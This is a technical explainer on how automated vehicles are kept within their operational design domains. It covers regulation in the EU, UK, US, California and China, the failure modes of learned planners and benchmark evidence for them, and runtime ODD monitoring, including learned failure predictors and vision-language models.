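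*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU and remains in force as amended. The manufacturer sets measurable limits for the ODD, and the automated driving system must detect when an ODD condition no longer holds. When it reaches a boundary, the system must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stop.

Under this scheme, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* allowed unlimited registrations, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 kilometres an hour. The limit still applies to city robotaxis.

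Under the valet parking rules, if a positioning error makes a car appear to have left its ODD, the car may continue without going to a minimal risk condition once the system confirms that it is still inside. This exception is narrower than the J3016 note about worn lane markings, which covers conditions that actually lapse briefly. Operators must also have a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD, such as a new car park layout.

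The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government a more direct role in setting the limits. Ministers authorise a vehicle for particular locations and circumstances, and can later vary the authorisation. If a person is in charge of the vehicle, the system can issue a "transition demand", and that person becomes responsible for the driving when a set period ends. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

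No US federal authority approves an ODD in advance. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and according to the Alliance, NHTSA has no legal power to review a safety case before deployment. It can still investigate after deployment and seek a recall. In July 2026 NHTSA invited comments on an update to its voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and remote assistance. The comment period runs until July 2027.

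California goes further. Under the deployment rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) introduced in 2018, a manufacturer had to state its ODD in the permit application and certify that its vehicles could not drive autonomously outside it. The application also had to describe how a vehicle would react if it ended up outside. The certification and the description are compatible because software can reliably keep a car within a mapped area but cannot prevent a sudden flood from taking it outside its ODD. The DMV proposed a wide revision of these rules in April 2025.

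China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, covers Levels 3 and 4. It was published on 30 July 2026 and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028. China's delegate told UN negotiators that the standard builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions. If nobody takes over from a Level 3 system, the car must try to reach the roadside and must be able to change lanes to get there. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The system then stays unavailable until someone restarts the car.

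| Rules | Who sets the ODD? | Who approves a change? | What must happen at exit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185, not yet in force | Manufacturer | Approval authority, though thresholds for system updates are still under discussion | Handover to a person where the feature allows it, otherwise a stop in a safe location |
| EU, fully automated vehicles | Manufacturer | Approval authority | Minimal risk manoeuvre |
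| UK, Act of 2024 | Government, in the authorisation | Government | Transition demand if a person is in charge |
| United States, federal | Manufacturer | Nobody in advance | No specific federal standard |
| California, rules of 2018 | Manufacturer, in its permit application | DMV | The response described in the application |
| China, from July 2027 | Manufacturer, subject to approval | Industry ministry, which approves vehicle models | Level 3: handover, then a minimal risk manoeuvre if nobody responds. Level 4: a stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in the lane |

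The main disagreement in the United States is over advance approval. AAMVA wants NHTSA to require it, along with independent review of safety cases and stronger enforcement of ODDs. The Alliance replies that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity for such deep assessments, and that long reviews would delay safer technology. It also wants manufacturers to be able to make small changes to an ODD without full recertification. Requiring full recertification for every new street would be wasteful, but a small change to the ODD can greatly affect how a learned planner performs. For example, permitting unlit streets might take one edit to the ODD, yet expose the planner to scenes that were rare in its training data.

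### What a learned planner has to satisfy

AAMVA praised the draft global regulation for setting out what an ADS must achieve without specifying sensors or algorithms. A manufacturer could therefore respond to an ODD exit with a separate monitor, a planner trained to stop, or both, but it would have to convince an assessor that the method works.

Nobody has settled how much evidence is enough. Under the general safety requirement, an ADS must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance complains that this comparison has no agreed measure, and that manufacturers do not know how many test scenarios will suffice. It would prefer the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is also in the draft, but that does not set a number either. In its proposed guidance, the European Commission judges test coverage by the operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario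 and traffic rules, and acknowledges that none of these is enough alone. The judgement is harder with a learned planner, because an assessor has no written rules to read and must rely more on the planner's performance in tests.

Explaining a failure is also difficult. SAE proposed guidance that would require manufacturers to analyse the root cause of any collision involving their ADS during real-world or confirmatory testing before approval. If the ADS contributed, the manufacturer would have to provide evidence that it has addressed the causes. With hand-written rules, engineers may be able to trace the collision to a particular line of code. In October 2026, Japan told the drafting group that end-to-end systems make such analysis difficult and can be hard to test reproducibly. It proposed that the group identify the issues, discuss whether these systems need separate requirements, and only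 then amend the text.

Retraining is also a problem because it can change how a car drives throughout its ODD while the written ODD stays the same. One UN paper on artificial intelligence rules out continuous learning on the road for regulated safety systems, and treats each retrained model as a new version that must be validated, verified and assessed again before a controlled software update. The Netherlands has since proposed managing AI through company processes, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. This would suit robotaxi operators that retrain often, but an authority would then depend on the company to notice if, for example, a model had improved in rain but become worse at junctions.

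In-service monitoring is meant to catch problems that approval misses. The European Commission presented research on possible warning measures, tested on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Such measures could show that a planner follows too closely, but they would not detect a robotaxi driving smoothly down a street outside its ODD. AAMVA has suggested a shared international database that would include cases of vehicles operating outside their ODDs. A car can report only the ODD exits it detects, but its operator could find some of the others later by comparing driving logs with maps and weather records.

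## Why does a learned planner not keep to its domain by itself?

Ordinary training gives a learned planner no information about where its ODD ends. The planner produces a trajectory for every input, even when its training data contained nothing similar. Small errors can carry the car into situations that are missing from the recorded driving, and the planner may have learned to respond to the wrong cues. In simulation, learned planners often fail when a familiar street contains an unfamiliar obstacle, although some do as well in a new city as in one they trained on.

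### A trajectory for every input

Suppose two planners produce the same trajectory in every recorded situation. One would stop at a flooded underpass and the other would drive in at 30 miles an hour, but the recordings contain no flooded underpass. Both planners therefore have the same training error, which gives the developer no reason to prefer the one that stops.

Planners that choose among several candidate trajectories have the same problem, because one candidate always scores highest. Some convert the scores $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

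$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If an unfamiliar scene lowers every score by 10, the probabilities stay the same. They rank the candidates against each other but don't indicate whether any of them is safe.

*SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls current end-to-end systems "uncertainty-blind" because their planners treat perception output as fully reliable. The planner it proposes estimates how likely each patch of ground is to be drivable and how ambiguous that estimate is, then favours trajectories that avoid doubtful patches. This could help where glare or a parked lorry hides part of the road, but it would not stop the planner from entering a street just past the service area, which may look perfectly drivable.

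Even a developer who penalises the planner for driving into simulated floods still has to find out whether it responds correctly to real ones.

### How small errors add up

A planner trained by imitation learns from situations that human drivers reached. Once it controls the car, its own actions determine which situations it meets next. If the car drifts half a metre towards a row of parked cars, it is still inside its written ODD, but it may be in a position that careful drivers rarely occupied, leaving the planner with few examples of how to steer back.

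Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly such errors can compound. Let $\epsilon$ be the planner's average error rate per step in situations that the expert reached, and let each step of a drive cost between 0 and 1. If $J(\pi)$ is the planner's expected total cost over $T$ steps and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

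The bound follows in two steps:

1. Over $T$ steps, the probability of making any mistake while still in the expert's situations is at most $T\epsilon$.
2. After the first mistake, the planner may be somewhere the expert never went, where $\epsilon$ no longer describes its error rate. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, so the mistake adds at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives $T^2\epsilon$.

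For $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the probability of a mistake is at most 0.1. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected extra cost would be at most 0.1. If mistakes compound, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$, a hundred times as much. The extra cost could reach 10 only if all the risk fell on the first step. If the risk is spread evenly, the first mistake comes about halfway through the drive on average, and the worst case is about 5.

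At ten plans a second, 100 steps take only ten seconds. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, the highest value possible, so it guarantees nothing. These bounds describe the worst case. On a wide, empty road a small steering error usually does little harm, and the next plan corrects it.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed training a planner on the situations its own mistakes produce. In this method, called DAgger, the planner drives, an expert gives the correct action for each situation it reached, and the planner is retrained with those answers added to its data. After several rounds, the data include positions the planner reached by mistake, such as half a metre too close to parked cars.

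The error rate $\epsilon$ can then describe the planner's own situations, and the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can always recover with an added cost of 5 or less, the bound for the same 100 steps falls from 10 to 0.5. If one wrong action puts the car in front of a tram, recovery may be impossible and $u$ can be as large as $T$, which removes the improvement.

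Reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulator also exposes a planner to the results of its own actions. Both methods can teach it to recover from drift, but only in the conditions where it practises. A planner that practises only on dry roads gets no examples of recovering on ice.

### Learning the wrong cue

A planner can also predict human driving accurately from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that receives images of the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This matches the driver's behavior in recordings, where the light and the braking occur together. But on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the model has no cue to start braking for a pedestrian.

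The dashboard example is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also report results from a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained two planners with the same architecture on overhead images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One planner also received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unused recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
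| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The planner with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to causal confusion: past positions reveal what the driver was already doing, so the planner can predict the next action by continuing it. The collision counts varied a lot, and the experiment does not isolate the cause. De Haan and colleagues' own tests give clearer evidence. When they added only the previous action to the input in the game Pong, for instance, the model again predicted better but played worse.

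More recent planners can have the same weakness. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a tendency to "drive by inertia", or to rely more on the car's current motion than on the scene. This is a problem at the edge of an ODD, where the car may need to stop rather than continue its recent motion.

Adding a language model does not clearly solve the problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models' answers to questions about cause and effect did not correlate with the accuracy of their trajectories. A model might therefore explain correctly why a flooded road is dangerous and still plan to drive through it.

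### High scores and poor driving

Open-loop tests can hide both compounding error and causal confusion because they compare a planned trajectory with the one a human driver followed, but the car never carries out the plan. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues demonstrated this weakness on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. One of their planners scored highly in open-loop tests by following the centre of the lane and largely ignoring other road users, according to *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026).

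Löwens and colleagues found a similar problem in NAVSIM, a newer benchmark. In its first version, a planner receives one set of recorded camera images and plans the next four seconds. A simulation scores the plan for collisions, progress and comfort while surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this an open-loop test with simulation-based scores, because the planner receives no feedback.

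Löwens and colleagues tested how much a high score depends on the current traffic. They replaced the camera images used by DrivoR, a leading end-to-end planner, with stored information from earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. The modified planner could use information about the road layout and usually busy places, but not about the cars, pedestrians or traffic lights in front of it.

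| Input to DrivoR | NAVSIM v1 score | Bench2Drive driving score (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 61.0 |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| Neither | 72.9 | 11.6 |

Human drivers score 94.8 on NAVSIM. A planner that could not see the traffic scored within four points of that, partly because it drove cautiously. It also received the car's starting speed and acceleration, which can show that the human driver had already begun to brake.

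The same change nearly halved the score on Bench2Drive, where routes are longer and each plan affects the next scene. But closed-loop testing does not always expose the problem. In HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator, the planner scored 32.2 with memories and 36.4 with cameras on 87 scenarios. Löwens and colleagues suggest that the mostly straight routes were too easy.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) separated planning errors from perception errors by keeping the perception of UniAD, an end-to-end driving model, unchanged and replacing its learned planner with each of 16 hand-written ones. In open-loop tests, the hand-written planner closest to human trajectories had an average error of 0.735 metres, compared with 0.947 for UniAD's planner. That hand-written planner scored 34.9 on HUGSIM's full set of 436 scenarios, while another with a larger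 open-loop error, 0.871 metres, scored 41.8. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best hand-written planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. A learned planner can therefore fail to respond correctly to a stationary car that perception has detected. Hand-written planning was not always better. Seven of the 16 planners scored below UniAD's, and one learned model in Look's comparison scored 44.9.

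Some of the gap arises because open-loop training rewards points close to the human trajectory, even if the car's controller cannot follow them smoothly. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports that an entry that refined trajectories to address this won a HUGSIM driving challenge. The refinement makes a plan easier to follow, but it does not check whether the destination is inside the planner's ODD.

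### Familiar and shifted conditions

Closed-loop tests can still reuse the kinds of scene in a planner's training data, and researchers have tried to correct this. CARNOVEL, from 2020, tests planners in the driving simulator CARLA on scenes missing from their training, such as hills and roundabouts. The later interPlan adds rare, dangerous interactions to nuPlan, but it tests planning without sensor input.

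Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) measured the effect of unfamiliar conditions more directly in *Fail2Drive*. They built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other changes a single element. For example, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, or an unfamiliar object replaces a standard obstacle. The changed routes cover 17 types of new scenario, and each planner drove the routes three times.

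The seven learned planners in the original study succeeded 22.8% less often, on average, on the changed routes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds results for newer planners, including TFv6 and BridgeDrive:

| Planner | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 20% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 31% |
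| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 32% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21% |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written) | 97.0% | 95.3% | 2% |

The newest planners do much better on both kinds of route, but their performance falls by about the same proportion as the earlier average. The hand-written planner is not a fair comparison, because it receives exact information from the simulator and Gerstenecker and colleagues extended it to handle the new scenarios. Its results mainly show that a car can complete the routes.

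Individual failures suggest that some planners had learned to recognise CARLA's standard props. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects, so poor vision cannot explain its mistakes. Its combined score at construction sites fell from 100 to 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. It also swerved around a harmless mailbox that was positioned on the centre line, much like a cone.

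Failures of this kind could undermine a planner's training for the edge of its ODD. If every simulated flood has a barrier in front of it, the planner may learn to stop for barriers. It might then drive into a flooded street that the city has not yet closed off.

The planners did worst when the right response was unfamiliar, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or following people on foot. In these scenarios, the four strongest planners in the original study lost an average of 53.6% of their combined score. They tended to keep following the lane instead of stopping or waiting. SimLingo, which can describe its actions in words, collided in 87% of the scenarios with pedestrians walking along the road. Its descriptions often referred to following a car or cyclist that did not exist.

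Some changes had little effect. The average fall was 7.2% when the unfamiliar object called only for slowing or stopping, and distractions beside the road did not affect most planners. One of the hardest tests used a wall printed with a picture of a road, which is an unlikely hazard. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer directly to real streets. But real streets do have blocked roads and people walking in traffic, and an ODD based on road type, speed and weather would include them.

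NavSafe-∞, another 2026 benchmark, has 280 photorealistic, safety-critical scenarios. According to *AutoAgent0*, DrivoR succeeded in 50.7% of them and another planner, DiffusionDrive, in 21.0%. There are no results for a matched set of familiar scenes, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from unfamiliarity and how much from difficulty.

### Would a larger model need fewer limits?

Some developers of end-to-end systems expect larger models and more varied data to solve much of this. In their view, a planner that has learned from many cities how junctions and kerbs work and how pedestrians behave does not need to learn each new city separately. If it also drives without a detailed map, there is much less reason to restrict it to mapped streets. A narrow ODD would then be needed only temporarily, for weaker planners.

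Published results give this argument some support. Löwens and colleagues removed all Pittsburgh scenes from DrivoR's training data, which left about 80% of the data, and then tested it only in Pittsburgh. They also held two CARLA towns out of training for Bench2Drive:

| Test location | Score after training on all locations | Score with the test location held out |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh (NAVSIM v2) | 39.0 | 42.7 |
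| Two CARLA towns (Bench2Drive) | 61.0 | 61.2 |

DrivoR did at least as well in places it had not trained on, so it probably had not just memorised the streets. A developer could reasonably use such results to argue for a wider service area.

The Pittsburgh result is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from NAVSIM v2, which barely penalises a planner for not seeing current traffic. On the standard test, DrivoR scored 46.7 with cameras and 45.0 with only memories of earlier drives. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a planner has adapted to how people drive in a new city. The score also rose by 3.7 points after a fifth of the planner's training data was removed. If that rise is partly chance, the test could miss a real loss of similar size.

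Bench2Drive tests reactions better, but its towns all use the same simulator, vehicles and types of scenario. The 200 Fail2Drive routes are in one of the two towns that Löwens and colleagues held out. DrivoR did no worse when that town was new to it, while other planners lost about a fifth or more of their successes there when the obstacles and events were new. Although the planners differ, this comparison suggests that new maps are much easier for planners than new kinds of events.

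More training data helps with some hard situations. In Look's comparison, training a planner called DriveZero with additional simulated data raised its average HUGSIM score from 42.6 to 48.7. Its score on the hard scenarios rose from 16.0 to 24.7, but on the extreme ones, where most of the added cars steer at the planner's car, it fell from 28.7 to 27.6.

These experiments do not show what a company could achieve with far more driving data and a much larger model. The cross-city results also leave out information a regulator would need before accepting a wider ODD, including crash rates on real streets and separate results for heavy rain, unusual local signs and police directing traffic. A planner that never stops for a flood can still have a good average score, because rare dangers have so little effect on the average.

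A better planner can justify a wider ODD, but the developer still has to collect the evidence and decide the new limit. Limits set by permits would remain even if the planner drove equally well everywhere.

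## How does a vehicle tell that it is leaving its domain?

A vehicle can run an ODD monitor, a program that estimates the conditions around the vehicle and compares them with the written ODD. Because a safe stop takes time, the monitor also has to predict whether the vehicle is about to leave the ODD. In a city, this often requires maps, weather data or reports from other vehicles, because the vehicle's sensors do not reach far enough ahead. Researchers have also trained monitors in simulation to predict when a learned system will fail. A monitor can miss an exit if it estimates a condition incorrectly, and it cannot warn about a condition that the ODD does not list.

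### From sensor readings to an alert

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines ODD monitoring as checking whether the conditions a vehicle's sensors measure at the current time and place satisfy its ODD. It adds that measurement methods remain largely unstandardised. Two cars with the same written ODD could therefore get different results on the same street.

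The robotaxi's ODD allows rain of up to 7.6 millimetres an hour (mm/h). A monitor could handle this limit in six steps:

1. Estimate the rain rate, for example from a windscreen sensor or from the effect of raindrops on lidar measurements. The map supplies other attributes, such as road type, and the wheels supply the speed.
2. Attach an uncertainty to each estimate. If the estimate is 7.0 mm/h with a standard error of 0.5, and errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 12% chance that the true rate already exceeds 7.6.
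3. Evaluate all the written conditions together. If each of the five conditions has a 98% chance of holding, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five hold is $0.98^5$, or about 90%.
4. Smooth the result over time, so that the alert does not flicker.
5. Predict whether the conditions will still hold when the car could next stop safely.
6. Alert the planner, a remote operator or both.

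Without smoothing, rain close to the limit could turn the alert on and off every few seconds. One remedy is to raise the alert at 7.6 mm/h but clear it only after the rain has stayed below 7.0 mm/h for a minute. Averaging the readings also helps, but it delays the alert. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 150 metres during a ten-second average. The averaging period should match the one in the written ODD.

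For the fifth step, *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) treats each reading as the true value plus random noise and forecasts the values several time steps ahead. Let $G_{t+k}$ be the conditions $k$ steps from now, $\mathcal{G}$ the set of conditions that the ODD allows, and $D_t$ the data so far. The system issues a warning when

$$\Pr(G_{t+k}\notin\mathcal{G}\mid D_t) > c$$

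The threshold $c$ is lower for a standard warning than for a critical one. Suppose the developer sets the two values at 10% and 25%, and the forecast rain rate for 20 seconds ahead is 7.2 mm/h with a standard error of 0.8 mm/h. The chance of exceeding 7.6 mm/h is then about 31%, so the warning is critical. If the standard error were 0.5 mm/h, the chance would be about 21% and the warning only standard. A less certain forecast can therefore justify a stronger warning at the same predicted rain rate.

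The warnings in that paper prepare a human driver to take over, but a robotaxi's warnings must reach a planner or remote operator that can act on them in time.

### How far ahead the monitor must look

Suppose the robotaxi is travelling at 15 m/s, about 34 miles an hour, and needs 20 seconds to reach a safe stopping place. If it keeps that speed until it gets there, it travels

$$15 \times 20 = 300 \text{ metres}$$

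To stop before leaving its operational design domain (ODD), a vehicle must predict the exit at least 300 metres ahead. If smoothing delays the alert by three seconds, that distance rises to 345 metres. Slowing down early reduces the distance needed only if there is a closer place to stop.

A camera or lidar may pick out a row of traffic cones 300 metres away on a straight, clear road. In a city, bends, buildings and parked lorries often block the view. Some conditions are also hard to judge from a distance even when the road is in view:

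| Attribute | Can sensors foresee it 300 metres ahead? | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Service boundary and road type | Usually not | Map and planned route |
| Road works | Sometimes, on a straight road | City notices, or reports from other cars in the fleet |
| Rain rate | Not reliably, because onboard sensors mainly measure rain near the car | Weather radar and short-range forecasts |
| Standing water | Rarely, because distant water can look like wet asphalt | Flood reports and maps of low-lying roads |
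| Darkness | Partly, if street lights are visible | Clock and map of street lights |
| Officer directing traffic | Rarely, because gestures are small and traffic can hide them | Reports of incidents or broken signals |

External data can be too coarse or too old to show that a vehicle is leaving its domain. Weather data may average rain over an area much larger than one street, and a road can flood before anyone reports it. A map can show the service boundary kilometres in advance, but it does not show road works that began after its last update.

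When an exit from the domain is hard to foresee, the developer can add a safety margin. If rain rarely intensifies by more than 0.05 mm/h each second, it will usually rise by no more than 1 mm/h in 20 seconds. The car could therefore start looking for a place to stop when rain reaches 6.6 mm/h instead of 7.6, though this would cause some unnecessary stops. The developer could also choose routes with more stopping places. If the car always had one within eight seconds, it would need to foresee an exit only 120 metres ahead.

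Neither measure helps with a burst water main just around a corner, because the car may be outside its ODD before any monitor could have predicted the exit.

### Shrinking the domain when a sensor degrades

A fault in the car can also make its usual ODD unsafe. Colwell (2018), in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed giving the car a version of its ODD that software can narrow to match the equipment still working. If a fault shortens the detection range, the car might then continue at a lower speed instead of stopping immediately.

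A paper from the same year by Colwell and colleagues calls the smaller set of conditions a restricted operational domain. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes the design. Health monitors check the car's systems, and a manager uses their results to determine the current restrictions. A separate monitor checks whether the car is operating within specification, and a supervisor selects an operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

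The size of the restriction depends on what the car can still do. Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, calculated a speed limit for rain, which shortens lidar's range and makes the road more slippery. They set the distance needed to stop behind a stationary vehicle equal to the distance $D$ at which the car can detect it:

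$$\frac{(v+\rho a)^2}{2\mu g}+v\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2a = D$$

Here $v$ is the maximum speed, $\rho$ the response time, $a$ the greatest acceleration during that time, $\mu$ the road friction and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The last two terms on the left are the distance covered before braking starts, and the fraction is the braking distance.

The same equation gives the maximum speed when a sensor is damaged. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a friction coefficient of 0.5, a detection range of 60 metres allows a speed of about 21 m/s (47 mph). If a fault cuts the range to 30 metres, the limit falls to about 14 m/s (31 mph). A robotaxi travelling at 45 mph when the fault occurs would immediately be outside its restricted domain, even if the street had not changed.

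*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a related idea called a µ-ODD, in which the car might drive more slowly and carefully on an icy road. Such restrictions need their own evidence, because a stopping-distance equation does not show that a learned planner drives safely at 30 miles an hour with a failed lidar, particularly if the lidar was always working in its training data.

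Colwell built a proof of concept on a research vehicle at the University of Waterloo. According to the 2020 review, Colwell and colleagues left for future work how the driving algorithms should use the monitoring results. A developer could give the restriction to a learned planner as an input and train the planner to respect it, or have another component enforce it. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites more recent work that links ODD monitoring to degraded driving, but finds that fallback policy still has little direct influence on how engineers design a vehicle's architecture.

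### Learning to predict a failure

A developer may be able to define safe driving without knowing every condition in which a neural network can drive safely. For example, a developer can easily require that a car stay in its lane, but would find it harder to list the combinations of shadows, rain and road markings that would make it drift. Researchers including Hazem Torfah and Sanjit Seshia have therefore trained monitors to predict the failures of a black-box system without using its internal workings.

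The term "ODD monitor" here uses ODD to mean the conditions in which the system can be trusted to stay safe. A developer's written ODD can cover fewer or more conditions, so a learned monitor might correctly raise no alarm on a street just outside a robotaxi's service area.

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, described the training process using an aircraft that steers along a runway with a camera and a neural network:

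1. Generate many scenes with different weather, times of day and starting positions, and simulate the aircraft in each.
2. Keep only information that the aircraft could reliably observe in service. The simulator knows its exact distance from the centreline, but the real aircraft has only an estimate.
3. Cut each run into short, fixed-length windows, so that the monitor does not depend on how the run began or on outdated events.
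4. Label each window according to whether the aircraft breaks a safety rule within a set time afterwards. This prediction horizon depends on how long the backup plan needs.
5. Resolve cases in which identical windows have different labels, then train the monitor on the results.

The length of the windows matters because a small patch of skid marks may disturb the network only briefly, while a long patch could lead the aircraft off the runway. With a suitable window, the monitor can respond to the long patch without raising an alarm for every mark.

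In a paper in Katsaros and Nenzi's *Runtime Verification* (2023), Torfah, Joshi and colleagues applied the approach to a simulated car. A neural network used camera images to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre, and a conventional controller set the steering. The monitors received 15 time steps of data on weather, sun angle, radar readings, upcoming turns and junctions, and the car's controls. They predicted whether the car would leave its lane or crash ten steps later.

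The theory behind such monitors offers a limited guarantee. Let $L_M$ be the trained monitor's error rate and $L_{opt}$ the lowest error rate of any monitor of the same type. With enough independent examples, training can ensure that

$$\Pr(L_M-L_{opt}\le\varepsilon)\ge 1-\delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the monitor's error rate is within five percentage points of the best possible for its type. If the best decision tree is wrong 10% of the time, a monitor that is wrong 15% of the time still meets the guarantee.

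A smaller margin of error requires far more data. In standard learning theory, the number of examples grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $d$ measures how complex the monitor can be. For $d=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, this expression is about 41,000 when $\varepsilon=0.05$ and just over one million when $\varepsilon=0.01$. The actual requirement also includes a constant factor. The examples must be independent and come from the same distribution as those the monitor will meet in service. Overlapping windows from one drive are not independent, and simulated streets differ from real ones.

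Torfah, Joshi and colleagues trained 100 decision trees, each on 50 simulated drives of 500 steps, to avoid relying on one large training set. They then combined groups of 10 to 100 trees by majority vote and tested them on 500 drives. Larger groups produced fewer false alarms and fewer missed failures, and consulting every tree added little delay.

They also tried choosing one tree from each group by repeatedly testing the most promising ones. Choosing from 40 trees took 10,087 tests under their stricter stopping rule and 2,221 under a looser one. The chosen tree usually made fewer errors than the group's average, but larger groups did not steadily improve the result. A strong tree was already among the first 20, and the method chose it again from some larger groups.

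The theoretical bound on the majority vote's error falls as the number of trees grows, but never below $2(L_{opt}+\varepsilon+\delta)$. If all three values are 0.05, the bound stays above 30% with any number of trees. The measured improvement is therefore more encouraging than the guarantee. But the experiment does not show that a real car could recover after an alarm, because the backup controller received the exact distance from the lane centre, which was available only in the simulator.

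Developers also have to choose how to balance false alarms against missed failures. A monitor that raised an alarm for every observation that could precede a failure would rarely let the car drive. Torfah, Joshi and colleagues therefore define the best monitor as the one that minimises both kinds of error, with an adjustable weight on missed failures. A robotaxi developer would probably set that weight high, but unnecessary stops in traffic carry risks too.

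Other researchers have tried to make learned monitors easier to inspect or more reliable. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues train monitors written as short logical formulas, which an engineer can read. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) learn a model of how the system changes over time, with ranges for its uncertain probabilities, and use it to estimate risk. They report that this works better than learning from collected data without such a model. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, uses failure rates from earlier tests to make warnings on the road more accurate.

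### Reading the street with a vision-language model

A monitor that checks whether a vehicle is within a written ODD needs an estimate of every attribute the ODD lists. Training a separate detector for each type of sign, surface and road marking would take a lot of work. A vision-language model might recognise them from written descriptions without extra training (zero-shot classification). To cover a new attribute, an engineer could add its description to the prompt.

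Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested this idea in May 2026. Three of the four researchers work at Volkswagen. They collected ten images for each of 232 concepts, or 2,320 images in all, mostly taken in daylight in Europe and the United States. They chose one main concept for each image and measured recall, the share of images in which the model identified that concept:

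| Category (number of concepts) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road markings (55) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Scenery (96) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Signs (27) | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Trigger conditions, such as signs that are hard to read (42) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Weather (12) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| **Overall** | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

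Even the best model missed the main concept in more than a quarter of the images. Maverick was less reliable with rare markings and small areas of damage, while Molmo had trouble with lane counts, damage and bad weather. The weather scores come from only 120 images, so Maverick's lead over Gemini is about ten images. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on the prompt. Recall was 0.40 when the model received all 232 concepts in a single list, and rose above 0.7 when Ünal and colleagues divided the work among five specialised prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. This required five queries and about 24,000 tokens per image, which would be slow and costly in a moving car. Asking the model to check its first answer reduced recall to 0.36. Asking it to identify the type of street first reduced recall to 0.22, because an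 early mistake limited the labels it could choose later.

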